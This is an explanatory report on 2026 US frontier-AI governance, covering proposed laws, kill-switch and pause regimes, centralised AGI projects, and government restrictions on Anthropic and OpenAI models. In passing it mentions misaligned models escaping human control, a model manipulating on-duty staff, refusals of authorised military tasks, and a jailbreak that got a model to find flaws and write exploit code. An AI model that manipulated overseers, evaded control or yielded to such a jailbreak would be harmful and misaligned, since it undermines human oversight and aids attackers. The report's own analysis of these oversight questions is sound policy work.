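His first principle is that companies should assess the risks from alignment, monitoring and security every time they start training a new frontier model or using it internally. The second is mandatory testing by government agencies or organisations they license. The third would require every frontier company to admit embedded evaluators on terms like those METR has at Anthropic. According to Hot Air, these evaluators could also come directly from the government.

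The fourth principle is a speed limit on recursive self-improvement, in which AI models help build better AI models. A mild form is already routine, as when a model writes code to filter training data. Amodei wants to prevent the extreme form, in which each model builds its successor without any human involvement or understanding. A misaligned model in such a chain could pass on its faults before anyone noticed.

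He therefore proposes requiring a company that develops a significantly more capable model to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using it to make future frontier models more capable. An agency could extend the wait substantially, and there would probably be narrow exceptions for safety and security work. Anthropic's 14-day rule is a shorter version of the same idea.

Lifland likes the proposal but considers it too weak on its own. He estimates that a 60–90 day wait would delay full automation of AI research by about two months and of nearly all white-collar work by about 3.5 to 5 months. These estimates are highly uncertain and rest on the generous assumptions that the rule starts in January 2027 and covers every small improvement to a model. Amodei's version applies only to "significantly greater capabilities", so a company that improved its models in small steps might avoid some of the waiting.

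The fifth principle would regulate the pace of frontier AI development. A qualified agency would set capability thresholds and safety and security standards for each, then block the training or deployment of any model that passed a threshold without meeting its standards. Amodei suggests CAISI, the AI safety body within the government's standards institute, for this role, but gives no numbers for the thresholds.

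This is the closest his plan comes to legally requiring that a model be aligned. Lifland disagrees with this part most. He would rather cap the computing power that companies spend on AI research and development, because he thinks the science of risk assessment is so immature that regulators would have to make contested judgement calls. A cap would be blunter, but officials can measure computing power more easily than alignment.

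Amodei also says that a federal law should mostly set a floor that states may exceed, and that complying with it should not shield a company from lawsuits over harm caused by its negligence. Mowshowitz, who criticizes much of the essay, strongly agrees with both points. A company seeking the lightest possible national rule would have little reason to ask for either.

### The bills in Congress

In June, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a draft of the *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026). It combined twice-yearly audits of the leading labs with a three-year freeze on state laws about AI development. House Democrats rejected it within hours, according to *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (Tech Times, 2026). Broadband Breakfast reports that 203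 state lawmakers from 42 states then signed a letter against the freeze.

The two sponsors turned the frontier AI part of the draft into a separate bill, the FRONTIER Act, and introduced it in July. Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) sets out its three tiers:

| Tier | Who is in it | Added duties |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | Has trained, or begun to train, a model with more than 10²⁶ operations | Publish a report on each new model; report critical safety incidents |
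| Large | Also has revenue above $50 million and at least $1 billion of AI development spending over three years | Publish and follow a safety framework; pass an independent compliance audit every year |
| Very large | Also has revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion of such spending over three years | Hire a government-licensed verifier for continuing assessment |

The licensed verifier would judge whether a company's framework and safeguards were good enough, whereas an ordinary auditor would check whether the company had followed its framework. The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) would count mitigation as good enough if it made a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, given the probability and size of both.

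This is a real result mandate, though possibly a lenient one. A developer that expected $2 trillion of benefits from a model could argue that a 1% chance of a $100 trillion catastrophe was acceptable, because the expected loss would be only $1 trillion. Many people would want a stricter limit on a risk of that size, especially if the benefits went mostly to the developer and its customers.

The verifier could lose its licence if models it had verified turned out to fall short, unless it had identified the problem and the developer had ignored its advice. Fathom (2026), a nonprofit that campaigns for this kind of verification, praises the bill for setting one standard without mandating a particular testing method. Fathom also wants the government to have more ways to make companies fix weaknesses before a catastrophe is imminent.

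As the bill stands, the Secretary of Commerce could suspend a model's development, release or internal use only after finding an "imminent catastrophic risk". A provisional order would last 45 days and a final one 90 days, and renewal would require a new finding. The company could demand a quick hearing, at which the government would have to justify the order. Defying an order could cost up to $10 million per violation per day, compared with $1 million for breaches of the bill's ordinary duties.

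Two provisions weaken the bill's control over labs. A company could change its safety framework and publish its reasons up to 30 days afterwards, although the framework would still have to meet federal minimum requirements. The Commerce official in charge could also raise the computing threshold by regulation but not lower it, so the bill might not cover dangerous models if they become cheaper to train, as Anthropic's framework says they may.

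The original bill would also have barred states from imposing similar new duties on developers. Its stated targets were SB 53, the RAISE Act and SB 315. In November, Trahan released a revised summary under which stronger state laws would survive. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) notes that the full text has yet to appear.

The narrower AI Kill Switch Act would require developers to keep the technical ability to stop a model from running, cut off users and shut the system down. The Department of Homeland Security could order a slowdown or shutdown after an incident, and fine a company up to $20 million a day for defying an emergency order. The bill would apply to systems that cost over $100 million in computing to train and that earned their operator at least $500 million in the previous year.

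The AI kill switch bill from Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran comes closest to naming an alignment technique, but an off switch is a safeguard for when alignment fails. They introduced the bill two days after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face attack, yet it might not have covered that attack. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026), the bill covers systems offered to third parties and excludes incidents during structured testing, whereas the attack began inside a test with an unreleased model.

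Other proposals would require government review before release. MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources* describes the American AI Security Act, under which the National Security Agency would have 30 days to examine a model, or 60 with an extension. The developer would generally have to carry out the agency's recommendations, but could release the model if the agency missed its deadline. The agency would check whether the model could help with cyberattacks or with chemical, biological or radiological weapons, so a model could pass without being tested for alignment.

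Senate negotiators have discussed a draft bill that would impose a legal duty of care on AI companies, let the federal government block unsafe models, and override state laws, according to Stan (2026) in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*. Senator Maria Cantwell's October framework comes closer to addressing alignment. MeriTalk's *Cantwell Releases Governance Framework for Frontier AI* reports that its federal standards would cover loss of human control, with independent audits before release.

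Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar want to ban superintelligence permanently rather than try to make it safe enough to build. WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026) reports that their broad definition includes systems able to "match or exceed human cognitive performance and capabilities". With a ban, lawmakers would not have to decide which alignment method to require, at least as long as everyone obeyed it.

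Congress has passed none of these bills. Democrats won both chambers in November and will take over in January, but with 259 House seats and 56 Senate seats, they would need many Republican votes to override a veto. Trump has called the claim that AI will destroy the world a "hoax". In *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) suggest that the states may move faster, since Democrats also took full control of six more state governments.

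## The case for a government-run project

A mandate would leave the same companies training the models, each with shareholders to satisfy and rivals close behind. Some people would rather have the state build the most capable models itself.

In the earlier example, Northgate and Calder would become two teams in one organisation. Calder's team would have no reason to skip the three-month alignment method to stay ahead, because nobody else in the country would be training a comparable model. A delay would cost taxpayers money, but the project wouldn't lose customers.

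Hastings-Woodhouse (2025) argues in *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* that a government running the only AGI project could set one standard for when to pause, and no careless competitor would gain from the pause. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, usually means AI that can match people at all intellectual work. She considers how to make a centralised project less dangerous if the United States creates one, but takes no position on whether it should.

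A state might also guard the models better. *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025) asserts that the Chinese Communist Party has almost certainly penetrated every American frontier lab. Outsiders can't easily check this, but the research organisation RAND found in 2024 that companies may need government help to stop a determined state from stealing model weights. According to *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024), no company at the time met the third of RAND's five security levels, at which it could probably stop criminal gangs or its own insiders. A lab that slows down for safety achieves much less if someone else is running a stolen copy of its model without the safeguards.

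Another argument for a government-run project is accountability, since voters can remove a government but not a lab's chief executive. OpenAI's Sam Altman seems to accept this. In March 2026, Futurism reported his remark that "it might be better if building AGI were a government project", though he didn't think this very likely on the current trajectory. He was answering questions on X just after OpenAI had agreed to put its models on the Pentagon's classified networks. Financial Express' *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman sparks debate* describes him as surprised by how much people disagreed over whether elected governments or private companies should have more power, and as firmly favouring governments. His deference has limits, though. Semafor's *Sam Altman pledges OpenAI deference to government amid Anthropic rift* (2026) reports that he also called the government's dispute with Anthropic "an extremely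 scary precedent".

Finally, a government that ran the only project could stop it with one order. Barnett and Scher, who oppose a national project, concede that it might make a later slowdown simpler, because fewer developers would have to coordinate.

### Aschenbrenner's forecast and the Commission's recommendation

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made the idea famous with his 2024 essay *Situational Awareness*. He predicted that the US government would have some form of AGI project by 2027 or 2028, because "no startup can handle superintelligence." He thought the free world's survival was at stake in the race with China.

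In November 2024, the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a programme like the Manhattan Project, dedicated to "racing to and acquiring" AGI. An article in Lawfare argued that the Manhattan Project was too narrow a model and that the Apollo programme was a better template for competition by the whole of society. Barnett and Scher note that both projects cost about half a percent of GDP in their peak years, which would be more than $150 billion a year today.

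Dubach's *Aschenbrenner's Receipts* checked the essay's forecasts in May 2026 and found that most of the technical ones were holding up, but most of the political ones weren't. The labs hadn't merged, Congress hadn't provided trillions of dollars, and the government hadn't used its emergency powers over industry to start a project. Aschenbrenner's deadline hasn't passed yet.

The government has a large AI programme, the Genesis Mission, which Trump ordered in November 2025. *Trump orders ‘Genesis Mission’ for AI companies to work on scientific breakthroughs* (Beaumont, 2025) describes its purpose as turning government data into scientific discoveries, with help from technology companies and universities. It doesn't replace the labs as builders of frontier models.

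### Plans for public ownership

Many people who want to nationalise AI companies are mainly concerned with who owns them. *If the Markets Reject OpenAI and Anthropic, the US Should Nationalize Them* (Schneier and Sanders, 2026) proposes turning both companies into public agencies if investors lose faith in them. National labs would take over the research, and local or regional bodies would run the data centres like water or electricity utilities. Congress would supervise the work, and the models would serve "democratic values rather than corporate profits".

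Schneier and Sanders would also drop AGI as a goal, which they call "fanciful and anti-social". If AGI is as dangerous as many researchers fear, giving it up would probably do more for safety than public ownership. But because they consider it fanciful, they offer no plan for aligning it. Their proposal would also take effect only if the companies failed, so it wouldn't stop a profitable lab from building something dangerous.

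The journalist Spencer Ackerman wants the government to take over AI companies without waiting for a crash. In *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies* (2026), he calls AI a weapon of mass destruction that oligarchs can't be allowed to keep. When readers thought he was proposing a bailout, he replied with *No Bailouts, Just Confiscations* (2026), whose subtitle offers the owners "$20 and bus fare". He argues from jobs and freedom as well as danger. He also dislikes the industry's growing ties to the security state, though the security state would presumably take a close interest in any lab the government seized.

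Other plans would leave the labs in private hands and give the public a share. Senator Bernie Sanders wants a one-time 50% tax on the biggest AI companies, payable in stock. Black Engineer's *America's New AI and Quantum Tech Strategy* reports that under his plan the government would use its voting shares and board seats to block decisions that could harm citizens. OpenAI's idea is much milder. Moon (2026) reports that Altman has floated giving the government a 5% share in each leading company. Black Engineer values that share of OpenAI at about $43 billion.

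Kalash (2026), in *Is the Age of Purely Private-Sector AI Coming to an End?*, suggests that government stakes in AI companies could be small and carry no votes, and needn't involve the government in running the companies. A stake of that kind wouldn't change who decides on alignment. Bernie Sanders's version might let officials veto a training run, but the government would lose money whenever they did. Adam Thierer, in R Street Institute's *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), opposes every form of public ownership, arguing that officials would end up choosing which firms and technical approaches to support.

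### A national project that aims to win

In the US National Project that Barnett and Scher describe, the government takes growing control of domestic AI development. It might merge the labs, back one of them, or start its own. Then it races to build AI far smarter than human experts, probably by having AI systems do the research. One possible goal is a military advantage so large that the United States could stop other countries from building dangerous AI.

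They list seven ways for this to fail:

1. China overtakes the United States.
2. Terrorists or rogue states get hold of dangerous capabilities.
3. The race leads to war or sabotage.
4. Progress stalls for lack of chips or because current methods stop working.
5. The AI is misaligned and humans lose control of it.
6. Even superintelligence doesn't provide a decisive advantage, for instance because nuclear deterrence still works.
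7. Somebody uses the AI to seize power, or political leaders can't bring themselves to use it.

Misalignment is one of seven things the project must avoid to succeed. Barnett and Scher suggest a smaller goal. A project that aimed at one specific strategic capability might need only less intelligent AI, which would be easier to control. The project could also use AI workers to build an economic lead instead of to make ever smarter AI. They would still much prefer that the project become an effort to enforce an international halt.

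### Projects shared between countries

Belfield proposes a partnership between the United States, its allies and private companies. It would begin with a pilot project, receive more money if the pilot went well, absorb the remaining frontier projects, and then seek agreements with adversaries. Countries and companies would join partly to get the advanced chips that frontier training requires. Belfield expects a joint project to be safer, more legitimate and less threatening than one run by a single state or by Big Tech.

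Part of his case is that training runs will soon cost more than almost any company can afford. He acknowledges that the plan would be much less compelling if better algorithms reduced the need for computing power. Kaplan's figures for Anthropic's 2026 models suggest that this is already happening to some extent.

The most detailed plan is *The International AGI Project Series* (January 2026), from the research organisation Forethought. It is modelled on Intelsat, the international body that built the first global communications satellite network. The nine founding members of "Intelsat for AGI" would be the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, plus four countries that matter to the chip supply chain: the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany. The project would hire one or more companies to develop AGI.

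Forethought's *An international project to develop AGI* proposes giving the United States 52% of the votes, enough to win any ordinary vote alone. Major decisions, such as when to deploy a model or what limits to put on its values, would need two-thirds of the votes and the agreement of six of the nine founders. Starting or pausing a training run isn't on the list of major decisions, so the United States could apparently decide that alone, within the limits of a safety policy that would need a two-thirds vote.

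The other founders would have a cruder way to stop development. Half of the project's computing power would be outside the United States, and the leaders of every founding member would have access to kill switches in the data centres. Forethought doubts that the United States would accept this. As a fallback, it suggests that each founder own some of the chips and be able to destroy them if it thought the others had broken the agreement.

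Members would agree not to train models using more than 10²⁷ operations outside the project without permission. If that limit applied today, companies could still train most of Anthropic's recent models on their own. The project could change the limit over time and would need to do so quickly.

Forethought wants a monopoly mainly for "breathing space", because being able to pause for even a few months at a time could be very valuable. It also wants to keep any one country from controlling superintelligence. The author has since become more hesitant about the plan, partly because ordinary commercial incentives now seem more likely to solve alignment, and doesn't currently intend to develop it further.

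| Proposal | Who would train the models | Main aim |
|---|---|---|
| US-China Commission, 2024 | A US government programme | Winning |
| US National Project, as Barnett and Scher describe it | The US government, or labs under its control | Winning |
| Schneier and Sanders | Public agencies | Ownership |
| Ackerman | Nationalised companies | Ownership, with safety as one reason |
| Bernie Sanders's wealth fund | Private labs with public board members | Ownership and sharing profits |
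| OpenAI's 5% stake | Private labs | Sharing profits |
| Belfield | The US, its allies and companies | Safety and security |
| Forethought | Companies under contract to a group of countries | Safety and preventing one country's dominance |

### How a cautious project could work

Few of these plans explain what would happen on the day an engineer noticed something wrong with a model. Hastings-Woodhouse's design does.

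Technical teams would have to report to the project's leaders at regular intervals, perhaps every quarter. They would also have to report whenever a model's "effective compute" had grown by a set factor or the model showed a capability on a preset list. Effective compute means computing power adjusted for improvements such as better algorithms. When Hastings-Woodhouse was writing, OpenAI's policy required new tests after every doubling of effective compute, and Google DeepMind's after a sixfold increase. The reporting thresholds would be well below the danger level to give the leaders time to think.

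For emergencies, she would copy CRITIC, the system that US agencies use to send urgent warnings to the president. In its first year, around 1960, CRITIC cut the time critical intelligence took to reach the White House from nine and a half hours to less than one.

Any member of the technical staff could halt a training run immediately. The order would go through a single colleague on duty, whom the project would keep away from the model to prevent it from manipulating them. The person who called the halt might have to justify it in writing within the hour. If the threat seemed credible, the matter would go to the project's board and a senior official a few hours later. Toyota's factory workers have a similar power and can stop the production line by pulling a cord. A spy could misuse this power to slow the project, but only briefly, because longer pauses would need approval from increasingly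 senior people.

Each model would also have to pass several checkpoints:

1. Before pretraining starts.
2. After pretraining, before the later stages of training.
3. Before the project's own staff use the model, for example to speed up research.
4. Before the model gets access to more systems, data or computing power.

At each checkpoint, the technical team would present a safety case, a structured argument with evidence that going further is acceptably safe. Nuclear regulators already require something similar from reactor designers, who must show that they expect a large core meltdown less than once in 10,000 years. The model would proceed only if a supermajority of the board agreed. On a five-member board that required four votes, two unconvinced members could block it.

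Congress would give the board this power by law, and the board's members would be civilians with expertise in AI risk. Hastings-Woodhouse takes the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board as one model. The president appoints that board's five members, the Senate confirms them, and no more than three may come from the same party. But the Department of Energy can reject that board's recommendations, and she wants the new board's decisions to bind the project. The new board would judge only technical safety and leave strategy and diplomacy to others.

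An audit team would look for flaws in the alignment methods and check whether people were following the rules. There would also be a separate team whose only job would be to estimate the risk of catastrophe at each checkpoint. Hastings-Woodhouse keeps that team out of the decisions because people who want to go ahead may understate the risk, even unintentionally.

An employee who disagreed with a safety decision could take it to a panel, ideally of three experts from outside their chain of command. A representative could argue the case to keep the employee anonymous, and the employee could appeal. Existing whistleblower law may not be enough, because it protects government contractors who report a "substantial and specific danger", and the dangers of a new AI model are often hard to specify.

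This is a far stricter regime than any lab has adopted. If Northgate's managers wanted to use their three-week method inside such a project, they would have to defend it to the board while the audit team looked for faults in it. But the design works only if people can judge whether a model is safe, and Hastings-Woodhouse admits that nobody can yet write a full safety case for models much more advanced than today's. She concludes that pauses will probably be necessary, and that following her rules would delay AGI until the science improved.

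Finding suitable board members would be hard too. She cites a survey of 111 AI experts, most of whom hadn't heard of basic ideas about catastrophic risk. The project would probably also want to hire many of the people who do know the subject.

### Bringing in the chips and the people

The government might be able to get the chips without buying any lab. The Defense Production Act lets the president compel companies to accept contracts for national defence and control who gets scarce supplies. Hastings-Woodhouse suggests the government could use it to take so much computing power that nobody else could train a frontier model. The companies would keep their owners but could no longer compete. Experts disagree about whether this would work, especially without approval from Congress or the courts.

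Building public data centres would be slower but less contentious. Altman has said it might make sense for governments to build and own their AI infrastructure, according to The Standard's *OpenAI boss calls on governments to build AI infrastructure*.

The staff are a harder problem because they can quit. Schneier and Sanders would pay them like civil servants and let anyone who objected work elsewhere. If private labs still existed and paid far more, many of the best researchers would probably leave for them, and the project would have domestic rivals again. If the law closed those labs, some researchers would retire or move abroad. Barnett and Scher mention patriotism, good pay, extra computing power and help with security as incentives for labs to join. A government would probably have to pay salaries much closer to the labs' to recruit their best people.

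Security clearances would shrink the pool of researchers further. The United States rarely grants them to noncitizens, and many AI researchers are foreign. The Commerce Department's June order against foreign access to Anthropic's models was a small example of what a classified project might require permanently. Forethought thinks an international project would recruit better, because it could hire researchers from allied countries and might reassure Americans who didn't want to work for their own government alone. Hastings-Woodhouse would put some work, such as developing methods of verifying treaties, outside the secret core so that fewer people would need strict clearance.

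Some of the labs' safety work could also be lost in a move to a government project. Barnett and Scher ask how a project would carry over safety work such as safety teams, model evaluations and deliberate attacks on the labs' own alignment methods. For example, METR's six evaluators have access through an agreement with Anthropic, which a government project would be free to end.

Models would keep improving while officials negotiated contracts and waited for clearances. But Barnett and Scher list bureaucracy among the things that might make a project less inclined to race. Delay could help a project meant to get alignment right, though it would be a serious drawback for one meant to beat China.

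### Whether a project built to beat China could stop

The Commission asked for a project dedicated to racing. An official who proposed pausing it for six months would be asking it to fail at the job Congress had given it. A company that pauses loses money and perhaps its lead, but its chief executive can accept the loss. Fortune's *Sam Altman on the burden of leading OpenAI amid AI safety concerns* (2026) reports Altman's view that safety, not business pressure, must set the company's pace. Two weeks later OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra. The leaders of a national project might believe that a similar decision would let China dominate the world.

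They could easily be wrong about that. According to Hastings-Woodhouse, several scientists from the Manhattan Project later concluded that mistaken estimates of German and Soviet progress had made them less careful than they should have been. The project accepted a small risk that its first test would ignite the atmosphere. In January 2025, the Chinese lab DeepSeek released a model that set off a panic about China catching up, although later analysis suggested that its performance was predictable from existing trends.

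A national project could also start the race its leaders feared. China might see it as a weapons programme and respond with one of its own, or with sabotage. Barnett and Scher argue that people need to move slowly to notice and solve problems, so a racing project would solve only the easiest ones. In the United States in 2026, a project would probably have a mandate to race, because Trump opposes slowing down.

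A state has a great advantage over a company because it can negotiate with other states. If Anthropic paused, it could only hope that Chinese labs would do the same. Hastings-Woodhouse wants the project to plan for a pause before it needs one. Under this plan, the United States would tell China that it had stopped, offer evidence of the danger if it could, and start talks on a treaty.

To limit how much the race distorts decisions, she would have a separate body assess China's progress, since the people building AGI might exaggerate it to justify going faster. The safety board's binding powers would also help by letting it refuse to approve a model even when the rest of the government was impatient. These protections would have to be in the law from the start, because a Congress frightened of losing to China would be unlikely to add them later.

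A treaty would also need a way to verify that both sides were complying. Inspectors can measure uranium enrichment, but an AI data centre shows no physical trace of which computations it has run. One proposed solution is to build chips that block forbidden training runs. An early report estimated that developers could have convincing prototypes after about 18 months of concerted work, so a project planning to offer China a verifiable pause would have to start developing the chips long before the pause began.

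## What happened when the US government directed private labs without a new law

In 2026, US officials took one company's best models off the market and held back a rival's for about two weeks, without any new law. They relied on powers Congress had granted for other purposes, such as export control and military purchasing, and sometimes on informal requests.

### The Pentagon and Anthropic's two limits

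The Defense Department began using Anthropic's Claude models in March 2025, under a government-specific usage policy. That September, it insisted that Claude be available for "all lawful uses". Anthropic says in court papers, reported in The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label*, that it agreed to drop all its restrictions except its bans on mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare.

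In February 2026, Trump and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth accused Anthropic of endangering national security. On March 4, Hegseth labelled the company a "supply chain risk" in notices under two separate laws. The label stops defence contractors from using Claude in their work for his department.

The two notices led to two lawsuits with opposite results. In August, Judge Rita Lin in California ruled that the department had violated Anthropic's right to free speech and struck down one of the labels. According to ABC News' *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk* (2026), she found that officials wanted to make an example of Anthropic for criticising the government and had no real basis for thinking it would sabotage its model.

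On September 25, a federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other label by two votes to one. ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) reports that the majority thought the department reasonably feared Anthropic might design Claude to refuse tasks the department considered authorised and necessary. The judges didn't doubt the company's good intentions but held that the law depends on a company's actions, regardless of its motives.

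Labs routinely train their models to refuse dangerous requests, so this reasoning could affect more than one contract. The dissenting judge, Karen LeCraft Henderson, wrote that the law doesn't cover "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions". The department also has a fair point, because no army wants equipment whose maker decides which missions it performs. But if the ruling stands, a lab that wants military business has a reason to build fewer limits into its models.

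Anthropic asked the appeals court on October 13 to reconsider. On November 18, the government opposed a rehearing by the full court (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Two days later, with the request still pending, Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, predicted that the full court would probably take the case, because it had reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018. Meanwhile, the department can keep removing Claude from its systems, though the rest of the federal government may still use it.

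### A review that companies could decline

In April, Anthropic announced that its Mythos model was unusually good at hacking. The White House prepared an executive order on frontier models, pulled it back in late May, and issued a slightly modified version on June 2. The text, in the Federal Register's *Executive Order 14409* (2026), sets up a review in three parts:

1. Agencies develop a classified test of how well AI models can hack, and the director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides which models count as "covered frontier models".
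2. A developer may give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other "trusted partners".
3. The government and the developer together choose which partners get early access.

The 30 days come before the release to selected partners, so the public could wait longer. The review is voluntary, and the order states that nothing in that section authorises a mandatory licence or any other requirement to get permission before releasing a model.

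The review would not cover a badly aligned model that was mediocre at hacking. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes an apparent shift in federal policy from AI safety, including alignment with human values, to security against threats such as cyberattacks. It also warns that major developers could decline to take part and that the review might be too short to find the risks.

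In a memorandum of June 5, the president came closer to asking for alignment by telling national security agencies to ensure that the AI systems they adopt are reliable, steerable and controllable. This condition of purchase could influence the labs, but it doesn't apply to models the agencies don't use.

### Nineteen days without Fable 5

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on June 9. Both used the same underlying model, but Fable had stronger safeguards and was for general use, while Mythos went only to selected partners for defensive cybersecurity work. On June 12, the company received a Commerce Department order barring foreign nationals, including its own foreign employees, from using either model. Anthropic couldn't check its users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone.

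Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) complained that the government's letter gave no specific details of the security concern. The government had learned of a report by Amazon researchers who had found a jailbreak, a way around the model's safeguards. They had prompted Fable to identify several software flaws and to write code showing how an attacker could exploit one of them.

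*Redeploying Fable 5* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that several less capable models found the same flaws, and that every model the company tested, including the much weaker Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same attack code. Anthropic had an obvious interest in this result. But if the result is right, the order removed Fable while leaving models on the market that could do the same thing.

Officials first asked Amodei to withdraw Fable voluntarily, and he resisted, according to a report relayed in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026). Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* cites an official who said the model had to stay locked down until the government had hardened its own national security systems, perhaps within weeks. If so, officials may have cared more about gaining time to prepare than about getting Anthropic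 to change anything.

On June 26, the government allowed Anthropic to give Mythos 5 to more than 100 American companies and federal agencies. Fortune (2026) reported that it was unclear what officials had required of the company. The department lifted the controls on June 30, and both models were available again the next day.

By then Anthropic had trained a better classifier, a smaller AI system that detects and blocks dangerous requests. The new classifier stops Amazon's technique in over 99% of cases, but it also flags more harmless coding requests. Anthropic says government researchers at CAISI tested both the old and new safeguards and agreed they were extremely strong. If the old safeguards were that strong, it is harder to see why the government had to remove the model so abruptly.

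The company also promised the government earlier access to important new models, staff to work alongside its testers, computing power for its research, and quick warnings about serious jailbreaks.

Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote that his department had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve Fable 5", according to the email company Paubox. The word "approve" was awkward because the administration had disclaimed licensing four weeks earlier.

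### GPT-5.6 and the secret framework

While Fable was offline, two White House offices asked OpenAI to release its next model, GPT-5.6, only to a small group of partners. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) describes this as the first time the US government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before its launch.

OpenAI agreed, and on June 26 it gave about 20 companies access. Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026) reports that the government had approved the companies, but OpenAI's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) says only that OpenAI had told the government about their participation. OpenAI also wrote that such a process shouldn't become the long-term default, because it keeps the best tools from people who need them, including those who defend computer systems. OpenAI judged that the flagship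 model had not reached the "Critical" cybersecurity threshold in its safety policy.

The administration gave OpenAI the go-ahead in early July, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026), and OpenAI made the model generally available on July 9. Fortune (2026) reports that Altman called the talks a "collaborative back and forth" and said OpenAI had made many changes during them.

OpenAI was formally free to refuse, but it had just seen the government act against Anthropic, a rival that had refused. *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, from the liberal think tank Center for American Progress, calls that action an implicit threat to every future frontier model. It also says the June 12 order starkly contradicts the earlier disclaimer of licensing.

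The contradiction is more practical than legal. The disclaimer covers only what one section of the executive order authorises, and another section leaves agencies' existing legal powers intact. The Commerce Department could therefore use export controls to block a model without relying on the voluntary review. But which law the government would use against a company makes little difference to that company when it is deciding whether to refuse a request.

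In early August, the administration reportedly finished the framework for the voluntary review but declined to publish it. It was still secret in mid-October, when Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, listed what outsiders didn't know, including which models it covered and who had access to it.

### The White House Accord

The accord that Trump and the leaders of six companies signed on September 29 is a single page, titled the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders*, from a conservative outlet, quotes much of the text. Each company agrees to four layers of control:

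1. Internal controls that monitor the capabilities and alignment of its models during training and deployment, and ensure that the models don't hack into systems.
2. An internal team that checks whether these controls work and gets problems fixed.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator that also assesses the controls.
4. An independent committee of the board that oversees the controls and receives reports from the internal team and the outside auditor.

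The accord is broader than the government's summer interventions because it mentions alignment and covers training as well as release. Trump called it "morally binding", but it is not legally enforceable, according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord*. Business Standard's *US AI accord* adds that the accord doesn't create a common government-appointed auditor or specify a single way of testing models.

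A company could therefore choose an undemanding auditor and still comply. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) summarizes the terms partly as "police yourselves". Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, attended the meeting but did not sign. The text does allow that turning the steps into law may eventually make sense.

### Soft nationalization

The research organisation Convergence Analysis uses the term "soft nationalization" for a gradual increase in government control over frontier labs that remain private. The government adds controls as its security worries grow. It might begin by monitoring a lab's work, then restrict who can use its models, vet its staff or buy some of its shares. Convergence Analysis presents this as a forecast, not a recommendation, and expects the US government to take full ownership only as a last resort.

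Officials may gain little from owning a lab if they already control the parts that matter to national security. Buying companies worth around a trillion dollars each would also be expensive and legally difficult. But these obstacles might not matter much if the government believed that superintelligence was close and that private companies would lose control of it.

The Cairo Review's *Will Washington and Beijing Nationalize AI Labs?*, written while Fable 5 was offline, divides the process into three stages. A formal takeover would become a serious option only after a crisis or if these stages did not give the government what it wanted.

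| Stage | What the government gains | Example from 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Visibility | Test results, incident reports and early access for its own testers | The voluntary review under Executive Order 14409 |
| Conditional permission | A say in who gets a model and when | Fable 5, Mythos 5 and GPT-5.6 |
| Operational integration | Classified development, priority access and some control over how labs use their capacity | Anthropic engineers working inside the NSA |

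The government did not go through these stages in order. It was already fighting Anthropic over military use, which belongs to the third stage, months before it set up the first-stage review. It also did not act as if it had a single plan. In early June, reports suggested that the NSA was using Mythos to look for weaknesses in Chinese networks, even though the Defense Department, which includes the NSA, had labelled Anthropic a supply chain risk three months earlier.

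### Speed without published rules

The best argument for informal direction is that it was quick. The Commerce Department acted three days after Anthropic released the models, while Congress had passed no frontier AI law by December. Officials could also adjust their demands as they learned more. They let selected defenders use Mythos 5 first, and cleared Fable 5 once Anthropic had a better classifier.

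The danger was also plausible. Anthropic says Mythos 5 is better at finding and exploiting software flaws than all but the most skilled human experts. Anyone who completely broke through Fable's safeguards might have gained much of that ability.

Critics accept much of this. In *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer*, De Mooy (2026) agrees that security reviews before release are reasonable in principle, because governments have reviewed technologies with both civilian and military uses for decades. The Center for American Progress concedes that another administration might have acted similarly against Mythos. Anthropic, whose framework would let an agency block models, objected partly because the order did not follow a transparent and fair legal process.

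De Mooy's main complaint is that nobody outside the government can tell what the rules are. Officials could publish a threshold, as they did with export controls on encryption. The government published the key lengths that triggered those controls, so companies knew their obligations, but it kept its assessment methods classified. An AI developer has no such number and can't predict before training whether its model will face a review.

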